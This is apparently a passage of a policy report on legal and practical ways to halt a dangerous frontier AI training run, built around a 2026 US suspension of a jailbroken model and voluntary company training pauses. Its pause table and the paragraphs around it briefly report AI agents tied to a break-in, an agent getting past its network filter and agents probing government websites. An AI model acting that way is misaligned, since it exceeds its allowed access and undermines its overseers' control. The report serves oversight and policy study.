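On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. On Thursday, according to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else.

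Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. David Sacks later said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports his account). A Commerce Department letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

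The government took about a day to decide, and the order worked in less than five hours. With the 3 days that the earlier examples allowed for detection, the total is about 4 days. The freeze of Russia's reserves, which was unusually fast, took 7 days counted the same way.

Some of this speed came from skipping steps. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, the tool it had used to block Nvidia's chip sales. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). In 2020, Pentagon objections held up the Huawei rules for weeks.

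The government may also have been wrong. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same attack demonstration as Fable 5. Anthropic ran that test itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read Amazon's report, also told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line". Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's analysis, sets out the case for acting anyway, which is that a government can stop the spread first and settle the technical merits later. That order seems right for a run that might be dangerous, provided that a false alarm delays the project by weeks rather than ending it.

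In this case the disruption lasted 18 days. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter against the jailbreak and agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively, DW reports, citing a letter seen by Reuters. Access returned the next day.

The order seems to have made later requests easier. That same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Such a request could be the quickest domestic tool. But delaying a product is a smaller sacrifice than abandoning an unfinished model that a company is relying on to keep its lead.

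### The same letter, sent about a training run

The June letter barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing the models, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, though the letter hadn't ordered it to switch anything off.

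A training run has no public users, and the company knows its engineers' nationalities. If the company received the same letter about a run in Texas, it could take the foreign engineers off the job and continue with the Americans. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export law covers model weights more clearly than any other part of an AI system, but that a control on them would mainly reach foreign staff, perhaps including the researchers best able to fix the problem. Losing those people might slow a run considerably without stopping it.

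It is also unclear whether the June order was lawful. Commerce cited a provision about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner types a question and gets an answer, since the user never receives the weights or the code. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

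Export law applies more strongly to an American operator's cluster in Abu Dhabi than to the same company's cluster in Texas. The chips in Abu Dhabi were exported under these rules, and the operator keeps sending software and technical help across the border. A run in Texas by American engineers sends nothing abroad until somebody copies the weights out of the country. So the export controls that worked in five hours may be weaker at home, contrary to what one would expect from the warnings.

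### Emergency powers and courts

The other candidates are older laws that Congress wrote for different purposes. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memo published by the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock et al. (2024) rank the Defense Production Act, export rules and emergency economic powers among the more promising ones. They are less hopeful about a section of the Communications Act of 1934 that lets a president close communications facilities in wartime. The memo considers oversight in general, which is easier than halting a run within days, but still concludes that a robust oversight system would almost certainly need new legislation.

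The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Congress has periodically renewed, lets a president require companies to put defence orders ahead of other work and allocate materials and facilities for national defence. In principle, the government could fill a cluster with its own jobs, leaving no time for the dangerous run. A company would reply that Congress passed the law to get things made, and that machines left idle are not needed for defence. *Would it even be constitutional to pause AI*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds no clear provision in the act for stopping an AI system built in the United States.

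The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis for most American sanctions. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, a president can block transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest. When an American company does a run on its own machines with its own money, the president has little to block. The law's Berman Amendment also exempts "informational materials", and a company could argue that these include models. According to the Harvard essay, IEEPA is an even weaker legal basis for stopping a run than export law.

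A federal judge can act within a day. A temporary restraining order doesn't require a hearing with the other side, and it lasts up to 14 days, with one extension of the same length. The government first needs a legal claim, though. In March 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, because the Atomic Energy Act expressly let the attorney general ask for such an order. There is no similar provision for AI training. (The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper had printed similar material, which is roughly what a copied checkpoint would do to an order against a run.)

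A new law could fill the gap, but it would face legal challenges too. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines challenges based on free speech, on an agency exceeding its authority, and on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantees of due process and equal protection. Courts have sometimes protected computer code as speech.

But courts also take time to stop a government, and in a ten-day crisis that delay might matter more than the quality of the legal argument. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, though no law allowed it. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later, and the government kept the mills for nearly all of that time. After the June 2026 order, the company Legion Legaltech sued on day 11, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A legally doubtful order can therefore outlast a short crisis if the company it targets obeys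 it.

### If the company refuses

Having a cluster on its own soil helps a government when the operator won't obey. In a ten-day crisis, FBI agents could reach a site in Texas within hours, but to stop the Abu Dhabi campus the US government would have to rely on Emirati police or attack it.

But the agents need a legal basis too. Ordinarily they would ask a judge for a search warrant, which can be granted by telephone if there is probable cause to believe someone has committed a crime. Wilfully breaking an export order is a crime, so if a company had kept serving foreigners after the June letter, agents could have arrived with a warrant that evening. But training a dangerous model is not in itself a crime. If the company took its foreign engineers off the training run and continued with Americans, it would arguably have obeyed the order, and the agents would have no crime to cite in a warrant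 application.

A president could send federal agents anyway, as Truman did with the steel mills. The guards at an American data centre would probably let them in, and the argument about whether they had the right to enter would come later. The equipment for cutting the power may also exist already. A 2025 Texas law requires large new data centres to let the grid operator disconnect them when electricity runs short. The law doesn't cover dangerous software, but the same equipment could cut the power in that case too.

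### The accord, the states and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for advanced AI). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Companies are to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and after release, and set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor is to check the monitoring again, and an independent board committee is to receive the results.

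Monitoring during training could produce the first warning sooner, which would help with the slowest stage in the 2026 incidents. But the results go to the company's board, and none of the four layers gives the government a way to stop a training run. The companies also choose their own auditors. The accord is voluntary, and the executive order issued the same day imposes no obligations on private parties, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The law firm still expects that such promises can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct. That could matter in a lawsuit after a disaster.

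State laws mostly require reports. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Neither law lets a state official halt a run. Under both laws, the deadline depends on the company recognising an incident, which took OpenAI's staff weeks in the summer.

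Two bills introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 would give the government direct power to intervene. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's training, release or internal use. Under the bill's text, in Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, a risk is catastrophic if it is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Officials could easily spend several days arguing about whether an unfinished model posed such a risk.

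The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a working way to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The homeland security secretary could order them to use it. A company that ignored a shutdown order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

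The $30 billion cluster in the earlier example loses about $16 million for each day it stands idle, so defying the order for ten days would cost the company only about $36 million more than obeying it. If the company thought the finished model would be worth billions, the fine alone would not stop it.

In July, Roll Call reported that lawmakers had reached no consensus on a federal framework. The administration hasn't settled the question either. In October it set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should have in overseeing AI, according to Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026). If the 120 days began on 3 October, when the press first reported the task force, they end on 31 January 2027.

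### Europe has a procedure

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Unlike the United States, the EU has a law written for the purpose, with defined steps. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the company, and may open an informal dialogue with it first. If the documents don't settle the matter, the office can test the model after consulting a board of member states. If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

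The company also has a right to be heard, normally with at least 10 working days to respond. That is two calendar weeks, so this step alone would outlast the ten-day crisis. The Commission can shorten the response period in an emergency, but it would still have to gather enough evidence to justify doing so.

The powers also apply to models on the European market. The act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, so a run in Texas or Abu Dhabi could finish before the Commission had a model to withdraw. The European process is fairer to the company than the June letter and probably harder to overturn in court, but it would be far too slow to stop a dangerous run unless the Commission had already begun the process for an earlier version of the same model.

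### The pauses that companies chose

The halts to training in 2026 came from the developers. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) for models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise.

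| What stopped | Who decided | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | About a day after Amazon's warning | 18 days |
| Reinforcement learning for OpenAI models nearing release | OpenAI | Announced 18 August, 29 days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its agents | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI | Same announcement | Until 28 August |
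| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Anthropic | Announced 31 August | Several weeks |
| Other training, testing and tool use with OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | By 25 September, at most 5 days after an agent got past its network filter | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards |

Press reports differ on what led to the September pause. The Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, so the table's figure of 5 days may be too low.

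No government ordered any of the four company pauses, as far as is publicly known. Once the managers had decided, their engineers controlled the machines and needed no warrant or export licence. A company that agrees about the danger is as useful in a crisis as a willing host, and would be just as useful if its cluster were in Abu Dhabi.

The companies also decided what to leave running. OpenAI's August pause covered models nearing release, so other training could continue. These cases provide little evidence of how a company would act if it disagreed with the government or believed a competitor would overtake it during the pause. Anthropic disagreed in June, and it took an order to make it comply.

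### A government that wants the run to finish

The case for building at home also assumes that the American government would want to stop the run. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the signing of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms offered to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

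The June order is evidence on the other side, since the same administration shut down a commercial model used around the world. But the administration feared what foreigners might do with Fable 5. Much of the government would want to finish a run that seemed likely to give the United States a large military or economic lead, and the strongest reason to stop might be a set of disputed test results. American officials would then be in the same position as the Gulf ruler in the warnings, with physical possession of the site and a reason to keep the machines on.

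An order can also have the wrong motive. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, questioned whether the June order came from security concerns or from the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to CyberScoop. If a shutdown order looks political, companies have more reason to fight it and scientists have more reason to doubt the danger. War on the Rocks calls for a permanent agency with emergency powers to review models, partly because the current process is so vulnerable to politics and personality.

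A dangerous run might be easier to stop at a cluster abroad, because two governments could stop it. Suppose the company won't stop the run voluntarily, and Washington has a 70% chance of being willing to halt it in time. At home, the run then has a 70% chance of being halted. At an American-operated site in the Gulf, suppose the host government has a 70% chance of cutting the power itself, a 20% chance of standing aside and a 10% chance of blocking any American order. The run stops if the host cuts the power, or if the host stands aside and Washington orders the operator to stop. The chance of that is 70% plus 14% (70% of 20%), or 84%.

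These numbers are invented, and they assume the two governments decide independently, which allies looking at the same evidence wouldn't do. The result also depends heavily on the host. If the host has only a 40% chance of acting, a 20% chance of standing aside and a 40% chance of blocking, the total chance of stopping the cluster falls to 54%, and the site in Texas is safer. G42's own chips have no American operator who could be ordered to stop them, so the chance of stopping them is only the host's 70% or 40% chance of acting.
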